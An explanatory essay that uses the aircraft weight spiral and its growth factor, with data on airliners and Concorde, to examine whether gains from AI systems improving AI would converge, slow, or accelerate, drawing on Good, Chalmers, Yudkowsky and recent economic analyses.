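# The aircraft weight spiral as a model for diminishing returns in AI self-improvement

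## What are the two loops, and what does it mean for a loop to converge?

The aircraft weight spiral is the chain of changes in mass that follows one change to an aircraft's design when the aircraft must still carry the same payload over the same distance. If a designer makes one part lighter, other parts can shrink too, which lets still others shrink. Artificial intelligence (AI) may have a similar loop, because companies now use AI systems to develop their next ones. In the aircraft loop, each round of changes is usually smaller than the one before, and the total settles at a finite figure. Nobody yet knows whether the gains from AI that improves AI would settle in the same way, continue at a slowing pace, or accelerate.

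### The two loops

Suppose an engineer removes a kilogram from the seats of an aircraft that is still being designed. The wing has less to lift, so it can be smaller and lighter. The landing gear can be lighter too, and the lighter aircraft needs less fuel. These savings lower the take-off mass (the mass of the loaded aircraft, including payload and fuel), which lets the engineer trim the wing, structure and fuel again. The same loop amplifies added weight. Barnaby Wainfan, an aerodynamicist at Northrop Grumman, worked through an example in *Wind Tunnel*, his Kitplanes column for people who build their own aircraft. Adding a 50-pound item to the design of a 1,700-pound two-seater requires about 7.5 pounds of extra fuel to keep the same range and 15 pounds of extra wing to keep the same stall speed, the lowest speed at which the wing can hold the aircraft up. The take-off weight therefore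 rises by 72.5 pounds. Adding the same item to a finished aircraft doesn't start this loop, because the wing can no longer be resized. The aircraft just loses some range or performance.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) divide the AI loop into two steps. AI systems take on research and development work, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers, and this larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Software improvements, such as more efficient training methods or better data, can feed back into research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Part of the loop already exists. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI developer Anthropic, where the share of approved code that AI systems wrote rose from low single digits to over 80 percent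 between January 2025 and May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. These figures measure how much work AI does, but not how much better the next system becomes as a result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives two reasons why that link could be weak: better general performance may not help with the particular activities that hold research back, and more research output may not yield better systems.

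### Good's argument

Before any system could start such a loop, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, argued in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that it would run away. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good expected an "explosive" development of science to follow, far faster than any before it. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it had none.

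*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the better-known version three years later. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

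Good could be right that an ultraintelligent machine would design a better one, and still be wrong that runaway growth would "unquestionably" follow. His inference requires feedback to be sufficient for runaway growth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rejects that assumption: "Positive feedback does not imply runaway growth." The aircraft is a counterexample. Lighter seats allow a lighter wing, which reduces the fuel needed, which allows a still lighter wing, yet the aircraft's weight never falls to zero.

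The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, identified the premise missing from Good's argument. He called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist Good's argument. He suggested that beyond some point, a 10 percent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, which would yield only 2.5 percent in the one after.

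A 2018 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) used chess as evidence that such returns diminish. Computer chess ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years while computing power and algorithm quality grew exponentially. If designing machines resembles playing chess, machine intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly, according to the post. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on the scale. On the Elo scale used for chess, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64 percent of the time, or odds of roughly 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. A linear rise in Elo points is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already noted that almost any measure of intelligence on which Good's argument succeeds can be rescaled into one on which it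 fails.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Writers on AI usually call the loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but disagree about what qualifies. In the loosest usage, any feedback from the abilities of AI models to the development of better models is enough. A 2026 note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who use the term this way. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a definition this broad could cover almost any technology in human history. Computer chips, for instance, run the software that engineers use to design better chips.

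Other writers require full autonomy. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor entirely by itself, and add, "We are not there yet". Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes Clark distinguishing this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up and the speed-ups compound.

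In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI systems now help to improve AI but denies that this leads to a sudden takeoff. He counts the process as recursive self-improvement (RSI) only if it accelerates, which requires a closed loop in which each model brings bigger improvements than the last and friction does not cancel out the gains. He expects friction to prevent this acceleration, and progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential.

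Asking whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) converges makes sense only if the term is defined broadly. If RSI means acceleration, a loop that settles down is not RSI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, deliberately uses the broad sense, which covers loops that explode, loops that only speed progress up by some multiple, and loops whose gains soon fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues drop RSI as a technical term and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, which occurs if AI systems are enough to make AI progress speed up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor or computing hardware.

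The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has also drifted. Chan and colleagues use it to mean that AI compresses years of advances into months or less, whereas Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capabilities go to infinity in a finite time. Someone could confidently expect the first and think the second impossible.

### Compute, efficiency and elasticity

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. A thousand chips running for 100 days provide as much as two thousand identical chips running for 50. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If better methods let a developer match last year's model with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The compute needed to match its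 accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so algorithmic efficiency on this measure grew by an average factor of about 2.5 a year.

The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by 1 percent and the other inputs stay fixed. If 1 percent more researchers make 0.5 percent more discoveries a year, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5. When the elasticity has the same value a at every scale, the output Y is proportional to the input X raised to the power a. With a = 0.5, a company would need four times as many researchers to double its discoveries.

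Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes. Suppose that 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 0.8 percent more capable, and that 1 percent more capability speeds up research by 0.5 percent. Then 1 percent more efficiency speeds up research by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 percent. Economists use this to calculate the strength of a whole loop from its separate links.

### The sum of the rounds

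A loop converges if the sum of all its rounds stays below some finite limit, however many rounds there are. The simplest case is a geometric series. Let the first change have size 1, and let the feedback ratio q be the size of each round's effect divided by the size of the round before. The total effect is then

1 + q + q² + q³ + …

The total after n rounds is S = 1 + q + … + qⁿ⁻¹. Subtracting qS from S cancels everything except the first term of S and the last term of qS, so S − qS = 1 − qⁿ. When q is not 1, dividing by 1 − q gives S = (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q). If q is between 0 and 1, qⁿ shrinks toward zero as n grows, and the total approaches 1/(1 − q). If q is 1 or more, the terms never get smaller and the total has no finite limit.

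| Feedback ratio q | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 6.51 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 1.1 | 6.11 | 15.9 | 1,164 | none |

At q = 0.5, the knock-on effects double the first change, and nearly all of the effect has arrived by the fifth round. At q = 0.9, they multiply it by ten but take dozens of rounds to do so. Small differences in q matter a lot near 1. Moving from 0.9 to 0.95, for example, doubles the limit from 10 to 20. These differences are also hard to see early on. After five rounds, the totals for 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 are about 4, 5 and 6, although only the first loop has a limit. Someone who has watched only a few generations of AI systems improve their successors would have the same difficulty telling whether the gains will level off.

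Adding 50 pounds to Wainfan's two-seater raised its take-off weight by 72.5 pounds, which is 1.45 times the original addition. Aircraft designers call this multiple the growth factor. A constant q of about 0.31 produces it, with successive additions of 50, 15.5, 4.8 and 1.5 pounds, and so on. In Chalmers's failing case, q is 0.5. The gains in intelligence of 10, 5, 2.5 percent and so on add up to 20 percent, or just over 21 percent when compounded, so the machines would level off at about a fifth more intelligent than the first one.

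Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the intelligence explosion, illustrated the same threshold in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. Enrico Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod drawn out a few inches at a time. While k was below 1, each pull raised the neutron level to a new steady value. The last pull took k to 1.0006, and the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the reaction down. Yudkowsky named the corresponding AI scenarios "fizzle", "combustion" and "explosion", for k below 1, slightly above it and far above it. He did not intend this as an argument by analogy, and it does not work as one, because Fermi understood uranium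 well enough to calculate k in advance, while Yudkowsky stressed that no one had a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve an AI.

### Three outcomes

Wainfan writes that "if we are lucky" each round of extra weight is smaller than the one before, and the design converges. That is a fair rule of thumb for aircraft, but shrinking rounds don't guarantee convergence mathematically, because their total can still grow without limit. A loop whose rounds reinforce one another can therefore end in any of three ways.

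A loop has a **finite total** gain when the gains from successive rounds shrink fast enough that their sum never passes a certain level. A constant feedback ratio below 1 guarantees this, and further rounds soon make no practical difference.

**Growth that slows but never stops.** The level rises by a smaller percentage each round, yet eventually passes any figure. Ord gives the example of a loop that adds 1/n on its nth round, so it adds 1, then 1/2, then 1/3. The feedback ratio is always below 1 but approaches it, rising from 0.5 to 0.67 to 0.75. The total grows without limit, but so slowly that it takes more than 12,000 rounds to pass 10. Growth can therefore be endless even with diminishing returns, in which each further round or unit of effort yields less than the last.

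Growth accelerates when the percentage growth rate rises as the level rises. This is what Cunningham and colleagues mean by self-sustaining acceleration, provided no outside input is growing. Their test is whether 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1 percent, counting every path through the loop. If the pace rises by exactly 1 percent, efficiency grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year, which is the borderline between slowing and accelerating growth.

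Both the feedback ratio and this elasticity have a threshold at 1, so they are easy to confuse. A feedback ratio that stays at 0.9 gives a finite total, whereas an elasticity of 0.9 means only that the percentage growth rate falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, the pace of improvement has risen tenfold by the time efficiency has risen a hundredfold. The percentage growth rate is then a tenth of what it was, but efficiency keeps rising without limit. Cunningham and colleagues call this case "fizzling out", while Yudkowsky uses "fizzle" for a loop whose gains converge.

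## Why does a kilogram saved take several kilograms off an aircraft?

Removing a kilogram from an airliner that is still being designed usually makes the finished aircraft two to five kilograms lighter. The extra saving depends on how far the aircraft must fly and how much of its empty mass varies with its take-off mass.

### The physical chain

In level flight, a wing has to produce as much lift as the aircraft weighs, so lighter seats allow a smaller, lighter wing. The smaller wing causes less drag, partly because the air has less surface to rub against and partly because producing less lift creates less drag. With less drag to overcome, the aircraft can use smaller, lighter engines. The landing gear can also be lighter because it has less mass to support on touchdown, and a smaller wing needs a smaller tail to balance it.

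The aircraft also needs less fuel. Over short and medium distances, the fuel an airliner burns is nearly proportional to its weight without fuel, according to Drela's *Design Drivers of Energy-Efficient Transport Aircraft*. For the typical jet in that paper, a flight of 3,000 nautical miles works out at about 0.19 kg of fuel per kilogram of landing weight. At 6,500 nautical miles, the figure is about 0.47 kg. Fuel use increases faster than distance because the aircraft must also carry the fuel it will burn later.

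With payload and range fixed, the chain starts again from the lower take-off mass. If the payload could change, the airline might add a kilogram of cargo, which would restore the original take-off mass.

### Ballhaus's growth factor

*Clear Design Thinking Using the Aircraft Growth Factor* (Ballhaus, 1955) proposed a single number for the whole chain, the growth factor, and recommended it for working out how much weight each item of performance adds. The growth factor is the change in an aircraft's gross weight (its take-off mass) divided by the change in fixed weight that caused it. Fixed weight, such as the payload, stays the same when the aircraft gets bigger or smaller, while variable weight, which includes the engines, the fuel and most of the structure, changes with the aircraft's size.

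John Singh Cheema, a student at Hamburg University of Applied Sciences, went back over the derivation decades later. As Cheema (2020), in *The Mass Growth Factor*, sets it out, gross weight W is the sum of the fixed weight F and a variable weight f(W) that depends on W itself:

W = F + f(W)

Suppose the fixed weight changes by a small amount dF. The gross weight then changes by dF plus whatever variable weight the new gross weight requires. If q is the extra variable weight needed for each extra kilogram of gross weight, then

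dW = dF + q dW

Moving the last term to the left and dividing gives the growth factor:

G = dW/dF = 1/(1 − q)

This is the limit of a geometric series with feedback ratio q. Ballhaus reached it by finding the gross weight consistent with the new fixed weight, without adding up any rounds.

Ballhaus's example was an aircraft weighing 100,000 pounds with a range of 5,000 nautical miles. Each extra pound of gross weight required 0.50 pounds of fuel, 0.15 pounds of engine and 0.23 pounds of structure and equipment. These add up to a feedback ratio of 0.88, which gives a growth factor of 8.3. He then increased the range to 6,000 nautical miles by replacing 6,500 pounds of fixed weight with fuel. That raised the feedback ratio to 0.945 and the growth factor to 18.2. A 20% increase in range more than doubled the total weight gained from each added pound, because the feedback ratio was already close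 to 1.

The algebra is the same whether dF is positive or negative, so if adding a kilogram to the seats makes an aircraft four kilograms heavier, removing one makes it four kilograms lighter. This symmetry holds for changes that are small compared with the fixed mass. Cheema's supervisor, Dieter Scholz, makes the same point in a conference presentation of the project, *The Aircraft Mass Growth and Reduction Factor* (Scholz, 2024). Engineers call the number a "growth" factor because aircraft tend to gain mass during design, but Scholz calls it a reduction factor when mass is removed and describes it as the secret to efficient aircraft design.

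### From one kilogram to four

To use Ballhaus's formula, an engineer must know how much engine, structure and fuel each extra kilogram requires. Cheema and Scholz avoided this by assuming that the empty aircraft and the fuel each keep the same share of the take-off mass when the aircraft is resized. The engineer then needs only the published maximum take-off mass, empty mass and maximum payload. Subtracting the empty mass and payload from the take-off mass gives the fuel mass.

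The Boeing 767-300 has a maximum take-off mass of 156,489 kg, of which the empty aircraft accounts for 55.7 percent, fuel for 19.3 percent and payload for 25.0 percent. Adding 1 kg to the empty aircraft raises the take-off mass by 1 kg. Since the empty aircraft and fuel together make up 75 percent of the take-off mass, that extra kilogram requires another 0.75 kg of aircraft and fuel. The 0.75 kg requires a further 0.56 kg, and so on, until the total increase settles at 4.00 kg after about two dozen steps. Of those 4 kg, 1 kg is the original addition, about 2.2 kg is extra wing, engine and other empty mass, and about 0.8 kg is fuel.

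The shortcut to the same answer is

growth factor = 1/(1 − fuel fraction − empty-mass fraction)

where each fraction is a share of the take-off mass. The payload, fuel and empty fractions add up to 1, so the bottom of this expression is simply the payload fraction. The growth factor therefore equals the take-off mass divided by the payload. For the 767-300, that is 156,489/39,140, or 4.00.

The average subsonic airliner in Cheema's calculations has a growth factor of 4.2, which corresponds to a feedback ratio of 1 − 1/4.2, or about 0.76. Saving 1 kg then leads to further savings of 0.76, 0.58, 0.44 and 0.34 kg, and so on. Counting the original kilogram as the first round, five rounds save 3.1 kg, or 74 percent of the 4.2 kg total, and ten rounds save 3.9 kg, or 93 percent. Each round saves about a quarter less than the one before, but more than three-quarters of the total saving comes after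 the first round.

### Results for 44 aircraft types

Cheema used an airline census to select the most common types in service until they covered 90 percent of the world's passenger aircraft, which took 42 subsonic types. He added two retired supersonic airliners, Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144. The averages count each type once, regardless of how many are flying.

The factor averages 3.9 for narrow-body aircraft, which have a single aisle, and 4.9 for wide-body aircraft. The wide-body average is higher mainly because these aircraft tend to fly farther and so devote more of their take-off mass to fuel. Less fuel-efficient engines and a lower ratio of lift to drag also raise the factor by increasing the share of mass devoted to fuel. Scholz gives a range from 3.1 for the ATR 72, a short-range propeller aircraft, to 15.6 for Concorde, although the Fairchild Metro/Merlin, a small commuter aircraft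 in Cheema's data, has a slightly lower factor of 2.97.

The feedback ratios below follow from these growth factors, as do the shares of the final change that arrive within five and ten rounds.

| Aircraft | Growth factor | Feedback ratio | Share after 5 rounds | Share after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATR 72 | 3.1 | 0.67 | 86% | 98% |
| Average narrow-body | 3.9 | 0.74 | 77% | 95% |
| Average subsonic | 4.2 | 0.76 | 74% | 93% |
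| Average wide-body | 4.9 | 0.80 | 68% | 90% |
| Concorde | 15.6 | 0.94 | 28% | 48% |

Concorde's feedback ratio is only about 0.17 higher than the average airliner's, but its growth factor is almost four times as large. After ten rounds, Concorde's weight spiral is still less than halfway to its limit. Only about 6 percent of Concorde's take-off mass was payload, so nearly every kilogram added to the design went into carrying the rest of the aircraft.

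An aircraft's size has little effect on its growth factor. The Twin Otter, a propeller aircraft of less than 6 tonnes, has a factor of 3.8, while the 347-tonne freighter version of the Boeing 777 has a factor of 3.4. Doubling the take-off mass, empty mass, fuel and payload together would leave the factor unchanged.

The factors for individual types are less reliable than the averages. Cheema obtains 6.0 for the Boeing 737-700, 5.3 for the 737-800 and 3.8 for the 737-900, three versions of the same aircraft. The payloads in his data are 11,610, 14,690 and 19,831 kg, though the 737-900 is listed with a lower take-off mass than the 737-800. A spread this wide within one family probably comes more from inconsistent payload figures than from engineering. The factor is take-off mass divided by payload, so any error in the payload directly affects it.

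### Does all the empty mass shrink?

A more serious problem is the assumption that the whole empty aircraft shrinks in proportion to its take-off mass. An aircraft with a lighter wing still carries the same number of passengers, so it needs as many seats, toilets and windows as before.

TASOPT, a program that Mark Drela wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to design airliners, shows which parts behave this way. As Drela (2016), in *TASOPT 2.16*, explains, the program calculates the mass of seats, galleys, toilets and other furnishings from the payload. It calculates window mass from the length of the cabin, and insulation from the cabin's surface area. Cockpit equipment has a fixed mass that is roughly the same for any transport aircraft. Even the skin of the fuselage depends mainly on the cabin. The skin must withstand the difference between the air pressure inside and outside,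 so its minimum thickness is

thickness = pressure difference × fuselage radius / allowable stress

Lighter seats change none of these three quantities. Some of the fuselage's weight does depend on other parts of the aircraft, because the fuselage needs extra material to resist bending, and a smaller tail bends it less.

Together these parts make up a substantial share of an airliner's weight. In *Weight and Fuel saving Potential Through Changed Cabin and Fuselage Design*, Fuchte, Nagel and Gollnick cite a Boeing breakdown of a typical single-aisle aircraft in which the fuselage structure is 10 percent of the take-off weight, and furnishings and operational items, such as seats and catering, are also 10 percent. As shares of the empty weight, they are 18 and 17 percent. The share for furnishings and operational items varies with the aircraft and how the items are counted. In a breakdown of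 the Boeing 757-200, it was only about 11 percent of the empty weight.

The average airliner has a feedback ratio of 0.76. If the furnishings and operational items, which make up 10 percent of the take-off mass, do not shrink with the rest of the aircraft, the ratio falls to roughly 0.66 and the growth factor to roughly 3.0. If the fuselage structure does not shrink either, the ratio falls to roughly 0.56 and the growth factor to roughly 2.3. The growth factor for a kilogram saved on the seats is probably between these two values, since part of the fuselage does shrink.

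Earlier engineers who separated fixed from variable mass reached similar figures. Like Ballhaus, Saelman (1973) obtained the growth factor in *The Growth Factor Concept* by differentiating gross weight with respect to fixed weight. His fixed weight included the payload, the passenger accommodation, the flight deck and the parts of the cabin structure that cabin pressure determines. Cheema reports Saelman's factors as 3 for wide-body airliners and 6 to 7 for a supersonic transport, compared with Cheema's own averages of 4.9 and about 14. Reclassifying 13 percent of the take-off mass from variable to fixed would close the gap for the wide-bodies. About 8 percent would be enough for the supersonic aircraft, because their feedback ratio is closer to 1.

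Other figures in Cheema's survey of the literature also tend to be lower than his own. A German aeronautical handbook counts only the engines, structure and fuel as variable mass, and gives an average of 3.4 for subsonic aircraft. In a 1999 textbook, Jenkinson and colleagues added 1,000 kg of structure to two airliner designs, resized them, and got factors of 3.03 for the 300-seat aircraft and 3.19 for the 600-seat one. A 2003 book by Müller on smaller aircraft gives a factor of 2. Wainfan's column in Kitplanes puts the usual effect at up to three times the added weight once the wing, fuel, engine and landing gear are all resized. Cheema points out that it is unclear which aircraft many of the published values are based on, so they are only weak evidence against his. But they match what one would expect if the cabin stays the same size.

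Two of the lowest figures in the survey are not really comparable with the rest. Roskam's 1989 textbook gives 1.93 for a jet airliner of about 126,000 pounds. The figure comes from a trend line through the empty and take-off weights of existing aircraft. Heavier aircraft on that line also tend to carry more payload, so its slope does not measure the effect of adding a pound to one aircraft while keeping its payload fixed.

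Torenbeek (1988) found that making an airliner's structure 10 percent heavier raised its take-off weight by 6.5 percent. Cheema converts this into a growth factor of only 1.3 by treating the extra structural weight as 10 percent of the whole empty weight. The structure is only part of the empty weight, so the added weight was smaller and the growth factor must be larger. For example, if the structure made up 30 percent of the take-off weight, making it 10 percent heavier would add 3 percent to the take-off weight directly, and the growth factor would be 6.5/3, or about 2.2.

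The simple formula is still useful, because it answers a slightly different question. Suppose that each kilogram of payload P needs c kilograms of cabin, and that the rest of the aircraft and its fuel make up a constant share s of the take-off mass W. Then

W = P + cP + sW

which gives W = (1 + c)P/(1 − s). An extra kilogram of passengers brings its own share of seats and fuselage, so it raises the take-off mass by (1 + c)/(1 − s) kilograms. That is exactly W/P, the ratio in Scholz's formula. A kilogram of dead weight brings no extra cabin with it and adds only 1/(1 − s). If the cabin and fuselage are 20 percent of the average airliner's take-off mass, the growth factor is 4.2 for a kilogram of passengers but 2.3 for a kilogram hidden in the seats.

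Cheema and Scholz say that a kilogram of payload and a kilogram of empty mass have the same growth factor. This is true of a kilogram of lead, which weighs the same whether it counts as cargo or as part of the wing, but not of a kilogram of passengers, because passengers need seats, which add to the empty mass.

A designer has to change what the cabin contains to make the cabin itself smaller. When Fuchte and colleagues stripped a single-aisle airliner down to its primary purpose, they found possible fuel savings of up to 9 percent. Most of the savings came from redesigning the aircraft with a smaller fuselage and fewer passenger amenities, while lighter technology alone made a marginal difference.

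### Steps toward one design

Designers do these calculations in rounds because each part of the answer depends on the others. They need the take-off mass to size the wing, but the take-off mass includes the mass of the wing. The rounds are steps in the calculation, and no one builds a separate aircraft for each one.

A course at Virginia Tech teaches students to deal with this circularity by trial and error (Raj, 2024, *Initial Sizing*). The student first estimates what share of the take-off weight must be fuel, using the distance and the likely efficiency of the engines and wing, and then guesses a take-off weight. Subtracting the fuel and the fixed weight from that guess leaves the weight available for the empty aircraft, which the student compares with the empty weight that similar aircraft have needed. If the two differ by more than 1 percent, the student changes the guess and tries again.

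Drela's program does the same job in more detail. It calculates the loads on the aircraft, then the structure that can withstand them, then the drag, engine size and fuel, and repeats the sequence until the total weight stops changing. Drela calls the result "design closure", meaning all the parts are consistent and the aircraft can fly its mission. In that study, the outer shape of the fuselage stays fixed while the wing, tail and engines change size.

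A second loop in the program searches for the design that burns the least fuel. It can change the wing shape, engine settings and cruising altitude, which stay fixed in a simple growth-factor calculation. When Drela slowed down a 737-class aircraft without changing the rest of the design, the aircraft burned more fuel. It burned less once the program could redesign the wing and engines for the lower speed, and the saving was largest when the program could adjust everything at once. A designer who reoptimizes an aircraft after saving weight may therefore gain more than the growth factor suggests.

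The number of rounds has no physical meaning. A better method of guessing would reach the same aircraft in fewer rounds, and the closed formula reaches it in one. Herbst (1969), in *Relation Between Design Iterations and Growth Factors of Fighter Aircraft*, recommended growth factors as a way to shorten repeated design calculations. The feedback ratio does have a physical meaning, because it measures how much more aircraft and fuel it takes to carry one more kilogram.

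An aircraft designer can calculate the total weight saving without working through each round, because the feedback ratio follows from masses that engineers can already estimate. In AI self-improvement, the rounds would actually take place one after another, because each new model takes time and computing power to train before it can help produce the next.

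## Where does the aircraft spiral stop working?

The weight spiral settles only if the aircraft's specification leaves some of the take-off mass for payload. The growth factor is 1 divided by the share of take-off mass that remains after subtracting fuel and the empty aircraft. As those two shares together approach 100 percent, the factor goes to infinity and, in Scholz's words, the design task "has no solution". Even with good technology, engineers can reach that point by specifying too long a range.

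### Range and the Breguet factor

In level flight, an aircraft's drag is its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, and the engines must produce thrust equal to that drag. A heavier aircraft therefore burns proportionally more fuel per mile. Over any given short distance, an aircraft burns fuel equal to a fixed percentage of its current weight.

The Breguet factor B is a distance that measures how low this percentage is. Flying 1 percent of B burns about 1 percent of the aircraft's mass. The formula is

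B = (lift-to-drag ratio × speed)/(c × g)

where c is the mass of fuel the engines burn per second for each newton of thrust, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the Airbus A320-200, Cheema uses a lift-to-drag ratio of 17.91, a speed of 230 meters per second and a fuel consumption of 0.0000163 kg per newton per second. These give a B of 25,761 km, or about 13,900 nautical miles. Better aerodynamics or more efficient engines would raise it.

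An aircraft that loses a fixed percentage of its mass per mile gets lighter exponentially. To fly a range R, it needs fuel amounting to this share of its take-off mass:

fuel fraction = 1 − e^(−R/B)

This treats the whole flight as cruise, which is a fair approximation. In Guynn's NASA simulation of a 737-like airliner (*Effective L/D*), cruise used 87 percent of the fuel.

Aircraft built for longer routes devote more of their mass to fuel, so the empty aircraft makes up a smaller share. Scholz represents this with a straight line based on statistics from existing aircraft, with R in nautical miles:

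empty-mass fraction = 0.5967 − 0.0000166 R

Subtracting both fractions from 1 leaves the payload fraction, so

growth factor = 1/(e^(−R/B) − 0.5967 + 0.0000166 R)

The table applies this formula to an aircraft with a B of 14,900 nautical miles, about 7 percent better than the A320's.

| Range (nautical miles) | Fuel | Empty aircraft | Payload | Growth factor | Take-off mass for a 20-tonne payload |
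|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 18% | 55% | 27% | 3.7 | 74 tonnes |
| 6,000 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 5.8 | 117 tonnes |
| 9,000 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 10 | 201 tonnes |
| 12,000 | 55% | 40% | 5% | 20 | 405 tonnes |

Doubling the range from 3,000 to 6,000 miles makes the aircraft 1.6 times as heavy, but doubling it again makes it 3.5 times as heavy. The last row extrapolates beyond existing airliners and beyond any range an airline would need, since no two places on Earth are more than about 10,800 nautical miles apart.

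The formula gives an infinite growth factor at about 18,300 miles. That figure is unreliable because it assumes the empty aircraft's share of take-off mass keeps falling in a straight line until it reaches 29 percent. If the share stopped falling at 45 percent, which Cheema takes as typical of long-range aircraft, the limit would come at about 11,900 miles. Counting the cabin as fixed mass lowers the growth factor for a kilogram of dead weight but doesn't move the limit, because the payload and cabin both shrink to almost nothing as shares of take-off mass near that point.

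Better technology pushes the limit further away. A 10 percent improvement in B would cut the growth factor from 20 to 12 at 12,000 miles, but only from 3.7 to 3.5 at 3,000 miles. More efficient engines slightly reduce the benefit of saving another kilogram, because the aircraft needs less fuel to carry each kilogram.

Ballhaus's 100,000-pound aircraft was much closer to its limit, with a feedback ratio of 0.945 at 6,000 nautical miles. At 5,000 miles, half its take-off weight was fuel, which implies a B of only about 7,200 miles. If the engine and structure requirements stayed the same, the feedback ratio would pass 1 just short of 7,000 miles. Beyond that range, each round of design would add more weight than the last, and the take-off weight would never settle. The formula 1/(1 − q) then gives a negative growth factor, which has no physical meaning.

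### Concorde

Supersonic airliners have come closest to the limit among passenger aircraft. Cheema puts Concorde's take-off mass at 187.7 tonnes, made up of 78.7 tonnes of empty aircraft, 97 tonnes of fuel and only 12 tonnes of payload. Its growth factor is therefore 15.6, compared with 12 for the Tu-144.

With so little payload, a small error in the estimated empty mass could have a large effect. If the empty aircraft needed 5 percent more mass at any given size, a Boeing 767-300 redesigned to carry the same payload would be about 13 percent heavier, and Concorde about 49 percent. If it needed about 15 percent more, no Concorde of any size could carry a payload over the required distance. These calculations assume that the whole empty aircraft changes in proportion to take-off mass, so they probably overstate the danger. Saelman's growth factor for a supersonic transport, which treats the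 cabin as fixed, was less than half of Concorde's 15.6. He gave about 10 for combat aircraft and said that rockets and spacecraft had exceptionally high factors.

Concorde flew, but keeping its weight down made it far more expensive than planned. Cheema quotes Jonathan Glancey's 2015 history of the aircraft, according to which engineers had to redesign it completely at least twice because of weight growth. The redesigns required more expensive materials and construction methods, and production ended up costing about four times as much as expected.

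A design can also become too expensive long before it becomes impossible. Cheema uses take-off mass as a rough substitute for operating cost, because it includes the aircraft an airline must buy and the fuel that aircraft burns. The growth factor then indicates the cost of carrying each kilogram of payload, at least for aircraft with the same range and speed. Concorde's growth factor was more than twice the Boeing 747-400's 6.5. Concorde's speed let it make more trips, which spread its purchase price over more tickets, but every extra trip burned more fuel.

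### Frozen designs

The spiral also weakens once the manufacturer has fixed the wing and engines. If an airline then replaces its seats with lighter ones, the aircraft needs less fuel, but nothing else gets smaller. Fuel still produces a small loop, since carrying less fuel means burning less of it. The feedback ratio of that loop is the fuel fraction, so the growth factor is

1/(1 − fuel fraction) = e^(R/B)

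For the aircraft in the table, saving a kilogram lowers take-off mass by 1.2 kg on a 3,000-mile flight, compared with 3.7 kg if the designers could still resize everything. At 6,000 miles, the figures are 1.5 and 5.8 kg. The fuel fraction is always below 1, so this smaller loop converges at any range.

Guynn's simulation shows why engineers must resize the aircraft to see the full effect of a change in weight. To find out how much the wing's weight adds to fuel use, Guynn set that weight to zero and then increased the drag until the aircraft burned as much fuel as before. The wing's weight had the same effect on fuel use as an 11 to 12 percent cut in the lift-to-drag ratio. Guynn changed the wing area, thrust and take-off weight at every step, because keeping them fixed would have left out the growth-factor effect.

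A finished aircraft that loses weight is left with a larger wing and heavier engines than it needs. One that gains weight may no longer meet its take-off or climb requirements. Cheema notes that airliners gain weight in service, for example when airlines install new entertainment systems or mechanics make repairs. Military helicopters also gain weight. In a 2001 Society of Allied Weight Engineers paper, James Wampach investigated the problem for the US Navy's SH-60R, which reused parts from older helicopters. Those parts had probably become heavier through repairs, paint, dirt and absorbed moisture.

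### Weight growth during development

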